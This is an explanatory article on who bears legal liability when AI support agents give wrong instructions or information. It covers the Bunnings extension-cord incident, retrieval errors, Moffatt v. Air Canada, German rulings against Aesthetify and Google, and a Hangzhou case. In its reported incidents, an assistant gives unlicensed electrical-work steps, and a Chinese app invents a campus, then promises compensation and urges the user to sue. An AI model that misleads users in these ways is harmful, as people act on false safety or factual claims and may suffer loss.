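# Who is liable when an AI support agent gives wrong operating instructions

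## What happens when a support agent gives a wrong instruction?

A support agent is an AI system that answers customers' questions on behalf of a company, by text or voice. Older systems offered menus about deliveries and returns. According to Inside Retail (2026), a trade publication, the Australian chains Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have recently begun to use agents built on language models, which can handle open-ended questions. Customers can now ask these agents for operating instructions, meaning how to install, use, clean, reset or repair a product. Some of the answers are wrong, and if a customer loses money, property or health as a result, the law has to assign the loss to the company that runs the agent, the maker of the product, the supplier of the AI, or the customer.

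Courts and tribunals have so far dealt mostly with wrong answers about fares, prices and credentials. Liability for a wrong operating instruction therefore has to be inferred largely from those rulings and from older rules on products and careless advice.

### The Bunnings extension cord

Bunnings is a hardware chain with over 500 stores in Australia and New Zealand. A customer in Queensland asked its AI assistant how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The assistant replied with six steps, according to Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses 'illegal advice' from its AI chatbot* (2025). Miller's *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information* (2026) dates the incident to December 2025.

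In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may replace the plug on an extension lead. The Queensland Government's *Don't do your own electrical work* lists this as electrical work, alongside installing a power point. Anyone who does such work without a licence risks a fine of up to 40,000 Australian dollars, and an insurer may refuse to pay for any resulting fire.

Inside Retail did not print the six steps, so it is hard to judge whether they were technically sound. The complaint was that the agent told the customer how to do the job alone instead of saying it needed an electrician. Neither Inside Retail nor Miller mentions an injury or reports that the customer replaced the plug.

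The correct rule was easy to find. WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs* explains that shops must display a warning sign where they sell plugs and cord extension sockets, and that online shops must show it where the customer can buy the item. The rule also appeared on Bunnings' own customer forum. In *DIY electrical and why you should never attempt it*, CSParnell, a member who described himself as an electrician of 20 years, had copied out the regulator's list, including extension leads, and a Bunnings community manager thanked him for the warning. Computer Weekly's *Bunnings shows off AI shopping agent at Google showcase* (2026) reports that the assistant drew on a 15-year archive of the company's do-it-yourself content. It is unclear whether that archive included the forum.

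Bunnings accepted that the assistant had given guidance on work for licensed professionals. It said it had immediately strengthened its safeguards so that the assistant would refer people asking about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a tradesperson. It also put a notice saying this above the chat box. A spokesperson added that any AI model carries a small risk of giving an incorrect answer.

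In 2026 the company replaced the assistant with Buddy, which it built with Google. Google Cloud's *Bunnings achieves 2x online conversions with Gemini Enterprise for CX* says the two companies wrote safety rules into Buddy that keep customers from attempting dangerous jobs. Bunnings tells customers in its terms of use that relying on Buddy's answers is "at your sole risk", but it acknowledges that the guarantees in Australian consumer law still apply.

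### How the answer goes wrong

Most newer support agents combine a language model with retrieval. A language model is a program that writes plausible text from patterns in a very large body of writing, and on its own it has no access to a company's current facts. University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) attributes the supermarket assistant's wrong prices to this, because a model without a solid connection to a live database can produce outdated prices. It could likewise give outdated instructions for a product whose manual was revised last month. Companies therefore add retrieval, which looks up their own documents before the model writes anything.

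In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Fincantieri, which makes naval systems and has over 100 manuals with hundreds of procedures in each. The software cuts the manuals into short passages, or chunks, and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the closest chunks. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way. The software then adds the closest chunks and the question to the model's input, and the model writes the answer. Some systems rank the chunks again before this step.

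Similarity mostly measures topic, though, so a passage can closely match a question and still be the wrong one. Rossi and colleagues found that retrieval was often imprecise because troubleshooting procedures resemble one another so much. Their users were trained operators who were supposed to judge each suggestion and could check it against the source text, but a customer in a kitchen usually has no such training.

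Four kinds of error matter most for liability.

A wrong instruction may be correct for a different product model or version. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to upgrade to the latest version of the operating system Ubuntu. The software retrieves steps for moving from version 16.04 to 18.04, and the language model presents them as the way to get the latest version. The steps are accurate, but for a different upgrade from the one the user needs. The security-software company Trend Micro warns its customers that AI-generated steps often depend on the product version, and that people who overlook this can end up with a partly changed system that is harder to repair than the original fault.

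Sometimes the model invents a part or a step. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied blind people who used AI tools to turn product manuals into instructions they could follow. In one example, ChatGPT was given a photograph of an assembly manual. It wrongly described one component as a metal mesh and got the shape of another wrong. ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, not a company's support agent, but support agents run on the same kind of model. The invented detail can also be very small. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes an assistant for the documentation of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, that returned 6444 when the correct value was 6443.

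Omissions are harder to spot because the rest of the answer agrees with the manual. The Kubernetes assistant sometimes gave only the first half of a two-part answer, and even a brief omission can change what an instruction means in practice. Splitting manuals into chunks plausibly makes omissions more likely. If the maker prints its warnings in a chapter at the front and the cleaning procedure on page 30, the software may retrieve the procedure without the warnings. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) classes a missed isolation warning (the instruction to cut the power before starting work) as an engineering defect, not just a wording flaw. This is an engineering classification rather than a legal one, but it treats the text as part of what makes a product safe.

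The last type of error, seen in the Bunnings case, is advice on something the user may not lawfully do or cannot do safely. The steps may be correct but still wrong for the person asking, because of who they are and where they live. A search for similar text does not account for either unless someone designs it to. In the Bunnings case, the right response would have been to decline and refer the customer to an electrician. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) classifies a closely related error as "abstention failure", in which the model gives an incorrect answer when it should have given none.

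### An example with figures: the espresso machine

The Bunnings incident caused no known loss, so an invented case is needed to show who would pay for one. A customer owns an espresso machine with a pressurized boiler. According to the manual, the user must release the pressure and let the machine cool before opening the cap. The customer asks a support agent how to descale the machine, which means dissolving the limescale inside it. The agent explains the descaling correctly but leaves out releasing the pressure and letting the machine cool. The customer opens the cap while the boiler is still hot, and steam and scalding water burst out.

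| Loss | Kind of loss | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burns | Injury | 4,000 |
| Damaged worktop | Damage to other property | 500 |
| Damaged espresso machine | Damage to the product itself | 900 |
| Renting a replacement machine | Expense that follows from the damage | 600 |
| Total | | 6,000 |

The currency does not matter. The split does, because a rule that covers the burns may not cover the machine or the rent.

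In version A, the manufacturer of the machine runs the support agent. In version B, the retailer that sold the machine runs it. Version B is plausible. Bunnings is a retailer, and so is the American chain Home Depot, which introduced an AI tool to answer online shoppers' questions (Kang, 2025, *Home Depot turns to AI to answer online shoppers' questions*). In both versions, the manual is correct and only the agent's answer is wrong.

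### Who could be liable, and on what basis

The customer's most obvious target is the deployer, the company that offers the support agent to its customers, whether or not it built the agent. In version A, the deployer is also the manufacturer. In version B, they are separate companies, and the manufacturer can point out that its manual contained the missing step. An AI supplier often provides the deployer with the underlying model or the finished support agent. Bunnings, for example, built its first assistant in-house but built Buddy with Google.

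More than one of these companies can be responsible for the same accident. Under Queensland's Electrical Safety Act 2002, several persons can have the same safety duty, and each must meet it even if another has it too. The Act punishes breaches with fines and prison terms. Whether an injured customer can recover money is a separate question, but liability for compensation can overlap in a similar way.

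The technical cause of the error affects which company looks most at fault. If the software never retrieved the page with the pressure warning, the natural suspect is whoever split up the manuals and set up the search. If the warning was in the model's input and the model left it out, the AI supplier looks more at fault, and so does the deployer, for its choice and testing of the model. The customer sees only the finished answer and cannot tell which of these happened.

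A claim also needs a legal basis, and there are three main ones. The first is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge the defendant against a standard of care, meaning the care the law expects of a reasonable company in its position. In version B, the customer might argue that a reasonable retailer would have tested the agent on the descaling question before launch, since descaling is routine and the boiler is the dangerous part of the machine. The retailer might reply that it did so many times and that this was a rare error. If the court accepts the reply, the customer can lose even though everyone agrees the instruction was wrong.

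Under strict liability, a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. For defective products, the customer typically has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The dispute then shifts to what counts as the product. The espresso machine clearly does, but it is much less obvious whether the support agent is also a product, or whether its answer is part of the machine's instructions.

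A contract claim is a claim that the other party broke a promise. Carelessness often does not matter here either, but customers can normally bring the claim only against a company they have a contract with. In version B that is the retailer, which both sold the machine and ran the agent. Version A can be harder, because a customer who bought the machine in a shop has a sales contract with the shop, which had nothing to do with the answer, and may have no contract with the manufacturer that gave it.

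### Why a wrong instruction is unlike a wrong fare

The best-known chatbot ruling, against Air Canada, concerned a refund on a bereavement fare. A passenger in that position loses money and nothing else. Lawyers call this pure economic loss: a financial loss that does not follow from injury or from damage to the claimant's property. Many legal systems are cautious about compensating it when the only complaint is carelessness. They are much readier to compensate burns. On this point the customer with the espresso machine should be better placed than the airline passenger, at least for the 4,000 and the 500. (Some courts treat damage to the product itself as economic loss as well, which would put the 900 and the 600 in doubt.)

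The timing also differs. A wrong fare can lead someone to buy a ticket, and the law has well-developed remedies for people who enter a contract because of a false statement. The espresso machine's owner had already bought the machine when the agent answered, so the answer did not lead to the purchase. Rules on safety information may also fit badly, because they are often written for leaflets packed with the product. Section 34 of the Queensland Act, for example, requires a supplier to ensure that information on safe use accompanies electrical equipment when the equipment leaves the supplier. A support agent produces new instructions for one customer months or years later, and probably no employee reads them first.

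A wrong instruction can also injure someone who never saw it. The Queensland Government warns that the danger from unlicensed electrical work may stay hidden until a fault occurs, and that it threatens anyone who comes into contact with the equipment. For example, a neighbour who borrows a badly wired extension cord could get a shock. The neighbour has no contract with the retailer and did not rely on the chat, so a claim would have to rest on negligence or strict liability. Under Buddy's terms, Bunnings deletes conversation logs after a base period of 30 days, so if the cord fails in the third month, the neighbour may need the customer to have kept a copy of the answer.

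## What did the Air Canada ruling decide?

Jake Moffatt, the passenger in the Air Canada case, kept a screenshot of what the chatbot had written about bereavement fares. Neither side disputed the wording, so the argument was about who should bear the cost of it. The case went to British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal, which offers in *About the CRT* to resolve civil disputes "without a lawyer, and without a courtroom". On 14 February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers loss) and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

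### From the chat to the claim

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The airline offers these to people travelling because a close relative has died or is dying. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

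That was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada said it did not accept such requests after the trip.

Moffatt booked the flight to Toronto the same day for $794.98 and the flight home on 16 November for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt also phoned the airline on the 11th and, according to Moffatt, an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Rivers had no evidence on whether the employee mentioned applying for the fare afterwards.

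Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The flight home left on the 18th, so the travel was not yet complete, but Rivers does not discuss this. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent the screenshot. An Air Canada representative replied on 8 February, admitting that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but also pointing to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon at some stage, which Moffatt did not accept, and the claim for $880 went ahead.

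### Duty, care and reliance

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers inferred that claim from Moffatt's complaint about relying on the chatbot (paragraph 24). Rivers took the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to be careful towards them, and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The claimant must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and that doing so caused them a loss (paragraph 25).

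In paragraph 26, Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because the airline was a service provider and Moffatt was a consumer. He wrote in the same paragraph that the standard of care requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells people is accurate and not misleading. Rivers made no separate finding of inaccuracy, which was hardly in dispute after the airline's admission by email. He noted the conflict between the chatbot and the web page in paragraph 17 and the admission in paragraph 22.

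In paragraph 28, Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". His reasons were that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the chatbot, but they don't really address whether the airline was careless. Rivers did not ask who wrote the answer, whether anyone had tested it or how long it had been wrong. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the page and the chatbot and from the airline's failure to explain it.

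In *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, a report for the news site Ars Technica, Belanger connects this finding to the lack of a warning that the chatbot might be inaccurate. Rivers never mentions a warning, so the ruling doesn't show whether one would have helped Air Canada.

In paragraph 29 Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the answer and that this was reasonable, because a customer cannot know that one section of a website is accurate and another is not. In paragraph 30 he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

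That last finding is a little hard to reconcile with the award. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement (paragraph 33). If Moffatt would have stayed at home, the starting point should be the whole price of the tickets, less whatever the trip was worth. Rivers instead awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. That amount fits a slightly different assumption, that a correctly informed Moffatt would have applied before booking and paid the lower fare. Enman-Beech (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among academics and practising lawyers, describes the loss this way. There would be less room for doubt with the espresso machine, because if the agent had mentioned the pressure, the customer would presumably have released it and not been burned.

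### Who called the chatbot a separate legal entity?

In the ruling's most quoted line, in paragraph 27, Rivers writes that Air Canada "in effect" suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He calls this "a remarkable submission" and rejects it, reasoning that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot.

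The phrase is Rivers's characterisation of Air Canada's argument, though many accounts attribute it to the airline. He puts quotation marks around the airline's "misleading words" but not around this phrase. He reports that Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and that it did not explain why. The law firm WeirFoulds' *Commercial Litigation Insights* nevertheless puts a version of the phrase in quotation marks as Air Canada's own suggestion. Business Law Today reports that the airline, "strangely", tried to argue it, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, still describes it as the airline's argument.

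That wording plausibly comes from Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024), which sets the conditions for its flights within Canada. Under Rule 5(J), in force since June 2020, no "agent, servant or representative" of the airline has authority to change or waive the terms. The employee who argued the case may have meant only that a chatbot, like a clerk at a desk, cannot rewrite the fare rules. This is an inference from the matching words, since the airline's submissions are known only through Rivers's summary. If it is right, the argument is much less odd, but not much stronger. Rule 5(J) would be relevant to a claim that the chatbot changed the contract. Moffatt's successful claim was that the airline had carelessly misinformed a customer, which can be true even if the contract never changed.

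The argument has also been connected with vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs. Meghan Higgins, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, makes this connection in the firm's *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*. That rule would normally help the customer. Hoyle (2024), in the same email discussion as Enman-Beech, argued that the airline would lose even if the chatbot were a separate person, because putting it on the website to answer customers gave it apparent authority, meaning that customers could reasonably take it to speak for the company.

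The authority argument looks even weaker for operating instructions. An answer about descaling an espresso machine does not purport to change any contract terms, so a clause saying that agents cannot change them would hardly apply.

### How Rivers reached $812.02

Moffatt had subtracted two $380 fares from the total ticket price and arrived at $880.36. Rivers changed this to $870.36 in paragraph 34 because he took the total to be $1,630.36. But the ticket prices, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt's figure was right and Rivers's was $10 too low.

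Rivers then sensibly added taxes and airport charges, which the $380 quote did not include and which Moffatt would have had to pay on a bereavement ticket as well. He made another $10 slip in the addition. For the flight to Toronto, $380 plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax is $464.23, but he wrote $474.23 in paragraph 38.

| | Rivers's figure | Correct sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price paid for both tickets | 1,630.36 | 1,640.36 |
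| Bereavement price, flight to Toronto | 474.23 | 464.23 |
| Bereavement price, flight home | 505.25 | 505.25 |
| Bereavement price, both flights | 979.48 | 969.48 |
| Damages | 650.88 | 670.88 |

Both errors reduced Moffatt's award, which should have been $20 higher by the tribunal's own method. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest from the date of the first refund request, and $125 in tribunal fees. The errors don't affect the tribunal's reasoning on liability.

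The $380 figure rested on Moffatt's account of the phone call. Air Canada made a general denial but didn't provide a different fare, although it was the party that knew the fares. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference in paragraph 36, assuming that the airline would have supplied evidence of a different fare if it had any. He also refused to deduct the $200 coupon because the airline had not shown that Moffatt accepted it.

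### What the airline left out

Missing evidence also affected the rest of the case. An employee argued for Air Canada. Daly (2024) points out that this tribunal generally does not allow parties to use lawyers, which may explain why such a large company appeared without one. Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing.

The airline relied on its tariff but filed no copy of the relevant part. Rivers held in paragraph 31 that a company cannot just assert what a contract says without producing it, and the contractual defence failed for that reason alone. He did not decide whether the tariff would have been a defence if the airline had produced it.

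The tariff would probably not have protected Air Canada, though no one has tested this. Rule 110, which dates from 2018, requires passengers to provide proof of the death before the airline issues the ticket, which confirms the undisputed point that the chatbot was wrong. Rule 105 excludes liability for many kinds of loss "unless such damage is caused by the negligence of the Carrier", and Rivers found negligence. (The airline revised Rule 105 in March 2023, so the version that applied to Moffatt's tickets may have differed.) Enman-Beech thought the airline's case was weak even in contract, because Moffatt could have argued that fine print does not become part of a contract when it contradicts what the company expressly told the customer.

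The ruling leaves a larger gap on the standard of care. In paragraph 14, Rivers notes that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the ruling explains so little about why the airline was negligent. He suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. The law firm Lenczner Slaght makes a similar point in *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), noting that the airline denied responsibility for the chatbot without identifying anyone else who was responsible. The firm wonders whether the parties would have argued these issues properly if more than about $900 had been at stake.

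A company facing a claim for serious burns would have strong reason to contest it, and *Moffatt* gives no guidance on how a court should judge the defence that the company tested its agent and the error was rare.

### Was it a generative AI chatbot?

Air Canada's chatbot probably did not use generative AI. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, reports that an Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that it may have been a rule-based system, which matches keywords in the question to an answer that someone wrote in advance. If so, the mistake came from an incorrect or outdated script.

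The chatbot may have used some form of AI, although National Magazine and Sookman both conclude that it used none. According to Belanger, the airline's chief information officer had described it in 2023 as an AI "experiment". It could have used an older kind of machine learning, which can sort questions into categories without writing the answers. Rivers had no evidence about whether the chatbot used AI, and his ruling does not depend on whether it did.

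Even so, later writers often treat the case as being about generated text. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI-related losses, classifies its main risk as "generated-output misrepresentation".

Whether the chatbot used a script or a language model affects how easily the finding on carelessness applies to other cases. If the answer was scripted, a person wrote it or failed to update it, and every customer who asked the same question probably got the same wrong reply. Someone checking the script against the fare rules would have found the mistake. An agent built on a language model may get the same question wrong only once in many tries. The company could still have been careless, depending on what it tested and how dangerous the product is, but a claimant could not prove that just by comparing two pages of a website.

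### Criticism, and how much carries over

*Moffatt* does not bind any court. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it, handles small claims under $5,000, according to Clicklaw Wikibooks' *Choosing the Proper Forum for Small Claims*. The tribunal's *Searching CRT Decisions* explains that its decisions do not set precedents or even bind its own members. Members can still follow earlier decisions, as one did in an unrelated dispute about an apartment building, describing them as "not binding but which I find persuasive". Lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, call *Moffatt* instructive for South Africa, where they know of no reported case on the point, and think courts there may well reason similarly.

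Academics quickly pointed out that the analysis is thin. Hedley (2024), who opened the email discussion, called the ruling a low-level decision in which the problem is "only rather superficially analyzed". Kirsten Thompson, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Dentons, told National Magazine that the case touches on many questions about AI and corporate liability but "only hints at answers".

Others replied that the result needed little analysis because it follows from ordinary principles. Hoyle saw no difference between a chatbot that gives a wrong answer and an FAQ page that displays wrong information because of a software error. The University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case* reports that two of the university's law professors, Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau, found the decision unsurprising, since whoever is behind an AI agent is responsible for what it does. Sookman,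 despite his criticism, traces the principle back decades. In a 1972 American case, a court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had produced.

The older cases do not fit language models perfectly. In the State Farm case, the court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, but no programmer writes a language model's sentences. Kelvin Low, the scholar Hoyle was replying to, avoided this problem by arguing that a company may use whatever technology it likes to make statements, "deterministic or stochastic" (stochastic meaning partly random), but should expect to be liable if they turn out to be misrepresentations. On this view, the company is liable because it chose to speak to customers through the machine, whether or not it could predict the words.

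That seems right, but it explains only why the chatbot's answer counts as Air Canada's, and critics find the ruling's reasoning weak on why Air Canada was careless. A deployer whose support agent gives a wrong operating instruction should therefore expect to lose the argument that the agent wasn't speaking for the company. It has a much better chance of seriously contesting whether it took reasonable care.

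The finding on reliance may also be hard to apply to the espresso example. Rivers asked why one page of Air Canada's website should be more trustworthy than another, and the airline had no answer. The retailer in version B could answer that the manufacturer wrote the manual for that exact machine and packed it in the box. The customer could reply that people ask a support agent so that they do not have to search the manual, and that nothing in the agent's answer hinted at a missing step. Rivers did not have to choose between arguments like these, because both conflicting statements came from the same company on the same website.

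## How have other chatbot disputes ended, including those with retailers?

Since the Air Canada ruling, courts in Germany and China have decided at least three more cases about wrong AI answers. The claimants in the two German cases won injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something. The Chinese claimant asked for money and lost. Elsewhere, sellers backed down before anyone sued, twice after a journalist contacted them. These disputes concerned credentials, reputations, a university campus, prices and a login rule, so applying them to operating instructions requires inference.

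### Hamm: the doctors who were not specialists

Aesthetify is a German company that offers Botox, laser and similar beauty treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. They star in their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Neither holds the title of specialist, which German doctors earn through recognised further training and an exam.

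On 3 April 2025 someone asked the support agent on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany.

A week later a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter asking it to promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the letter. The company switched the agent off, had it reworked and admitted that the answers were wrong, but did not sign the promise or pay. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point (case 4 UKl 3/25).

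The law firm Härting explains that the claim rested on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial acts. These can include false statements about a trader's qualifications. However, the misleading act must be the company's own conduct. Aesthetify argued that the agent's answers were not its conduct because the agent worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided what it should tell anyone.

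The court disagreed. It held that a company can act through software if the company is responsible for the software and has enough influence over it. After the warning letter, Aesthetify had the agent instructed to reply neutrally to any question containing the German word for a specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from the agent's answers. Because these changes worked, the court concluded that Aesthetify had controlled the agent all along.

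The judges relied partly on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that assembled contracts from a customer's answers. That program used text that people had written in advance, which a language model might not do. The Hamm court acknowledged the difference but thought it unimportant, because in both cases the software handled the request without human involvement.

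Aesthetify also said, without success, that an outside firm had built and trained the agent using only the company's own web pages and FAQs, none of which contained the false titles. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises the court's view that the company would be responsible even if the agent had received only correct data. The espresso retailer would probably begin its defence similarly, by producing a correct manual. If a court followed Hamm, the manual would not stop the agent's answer from counting as the retailer's own, though it could still be evidence of care in a negligence claim.

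The association did not have to prove carelessness. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a duty-of-care test, and its reasons give a better description of what a company should do before launch than anything in the Air Canada ruling. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. Companies also have to meet particularly strict standards where health is at stake. The court thought a careful company would have foreseen both the question and the risk of an invented answer, and could easily have prevented such an answer.

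Most of the Hamm court's reasoning also applies to the espresso machine. How to descale it is as obvious a question as whether a doctor is a specialist, and a pressurized boiler is a clear danger to health. The argument that the error was easy to prevent is weaker here. Aesthetify could block a single word, but the espresso agent left out a step, and a filter that deletes words cannot restore it. The retailer would need to check that every answer about descaling mentions the pressure. That seems feasible for one known hazard, but much harder for every hazard of every product in a large shop. The Hamm court also had hindsight, because the association had already told everyone which question produced the wrong answer.

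Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges saw no basis for assuming this. They thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company would hardly have installed an agent if it expected customers to distrust it. They did not decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the wrong answer with a leading question.

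The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing the two doctors as specialists and to pay the €260 plus interest and costs. Aesthetify could be fined up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of the ban. No patient took part in the case or received compensation. A similar order might protect future espresso customers, but it would not help the customer who was burned.

DLA Piper suggests that Hamm and the Air Canada case may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell people. This description fits Hamm reasonably well but Air Canada less well, since the Canadian tribunal did find negligence, though its reasons were thin. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, writes that Swiss courts would probably reach a similar conclusion under Switzerland's unfair competition law. The same article includes a German lawyer's view that the principle may extend to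 contract, warranty and damages claims. As far as is known, no court has yet relied on Hamm to extend it that way.

The judgment was not final in June 2026. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements was new. It is unclear whether Aesthetify has appealed. DLA Piper describes the case as on appeal, while CMS and Eckert report only that the court allowed an appeal.

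### Munich: Google's false summaries

Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ruled against Google in case 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, someone had searched for the name of their online shop and the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary that appears with the search results, began with "yes" and accused the publishers of, among other things, luring customers into subscriptions and billing them after phone calls that never took place.

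The software had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention them. A support agent that retrieves the steps for the wrong espresso machine makes a similar mistake.

Under the German Civil Code, a company can demand that anyone who directly interferes with its right to its good name stop, even if the interference was not careless. Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's content, and so had to act only once someone pointed out an obvious violation. The court rejected this because the overview was Google's own content (paragraphs 30 to 36). The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the system that wrote it. Because the overview was its own content,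 Google also could not use the exemptions that EU law gives to companies that merely host or find other people's material.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held in paragraph 43 that a listener's ability to find out the truth does not normally excuse the speaker. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The espresso retailer could expect a similar reply if it argued that the customer should have read the manual. However, the option of checking may matter more against the customer, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation depends on reasonable reliance and the publishers' claim did not.

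In paragraph 45 the court considered whether Google should have to check a statement only after a complaint. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Such a rule would work badly for dangerous instructions, because the first customer to burn their hands would have no claim if nobody had complained yet.

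The publishers obtained an interim injunction covering most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused the rest and ordered the publishers to pay a fifth of the court costs. They had not asked for damages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) and Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. The appeal's outcome is not known.

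This case differs from one in which a customer follows bad advice. Google's AI Overview is part of a search engine, not a support agent for Google's own products. The publishers were third parties whom the answer described, and they neither asked the question nor acted on the answer. The ruling is more useful for deciding who is responsible for what an AI writes. If Google is responsible for a summary of strangers' web pages, a retailer will find it difficult to deny responsibility for an answer about a machine it sold.

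Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend the result in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame*. They think a company that would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by its staff should not escape liability by using a machine. They also estimate that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary.

Other claimants have been less successful. On 1 June, a Berlin regional court rejected a perfume company's application for an interim injunction over AI-generated content about imitation fragrances (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses this decision alongside the Munich one. The two outcomes do not necessarily conflict, because the perfume company relied on trade mark and competition law, while the publishers in the Munich case relied on their right to a good name.

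### Hangzhou: an invented campus and a promise of 100,000 yuan

City News Service reports that in June 2025 a Chinese man named Liang used an AI app to look up a university, to help a sibling apply. The app described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when he objected. Its output then read: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." That is about 14,400 US dollars, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The app also recommended suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the app's developer there for 9,999 yuan. A later Chinese newspaper account, *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任* (2026), gives the filing date as 25 July.

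The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. Its full text was still not public in February 2026, but *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives a detailed account in the People's Court Daily, a Chinese legal newspaper. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, summarises the case in English.

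The court first rejected the argument that the app's promise was binding. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a binding declaration. The court found no sign that the developer had used the app to make the promise or had agreed to be bound by what the app generated. It also thought that a user could not reasonably rely on a promise a machine had produced at random.

Liang also claimed that the wrong information had made him miss a chance to apply and had cost him money to check and dispute. The court first had to choose between strict product liability and fault-based liability. It chose fault-based liability, for four reasons:

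- The app is a service without a fixed purpose or any workable quality standard, and so is not a product.
- Information is not usually highly dangerous.
- The developer cannot foresee or control each answer well enough.
- Strict liability might hold back the industry.

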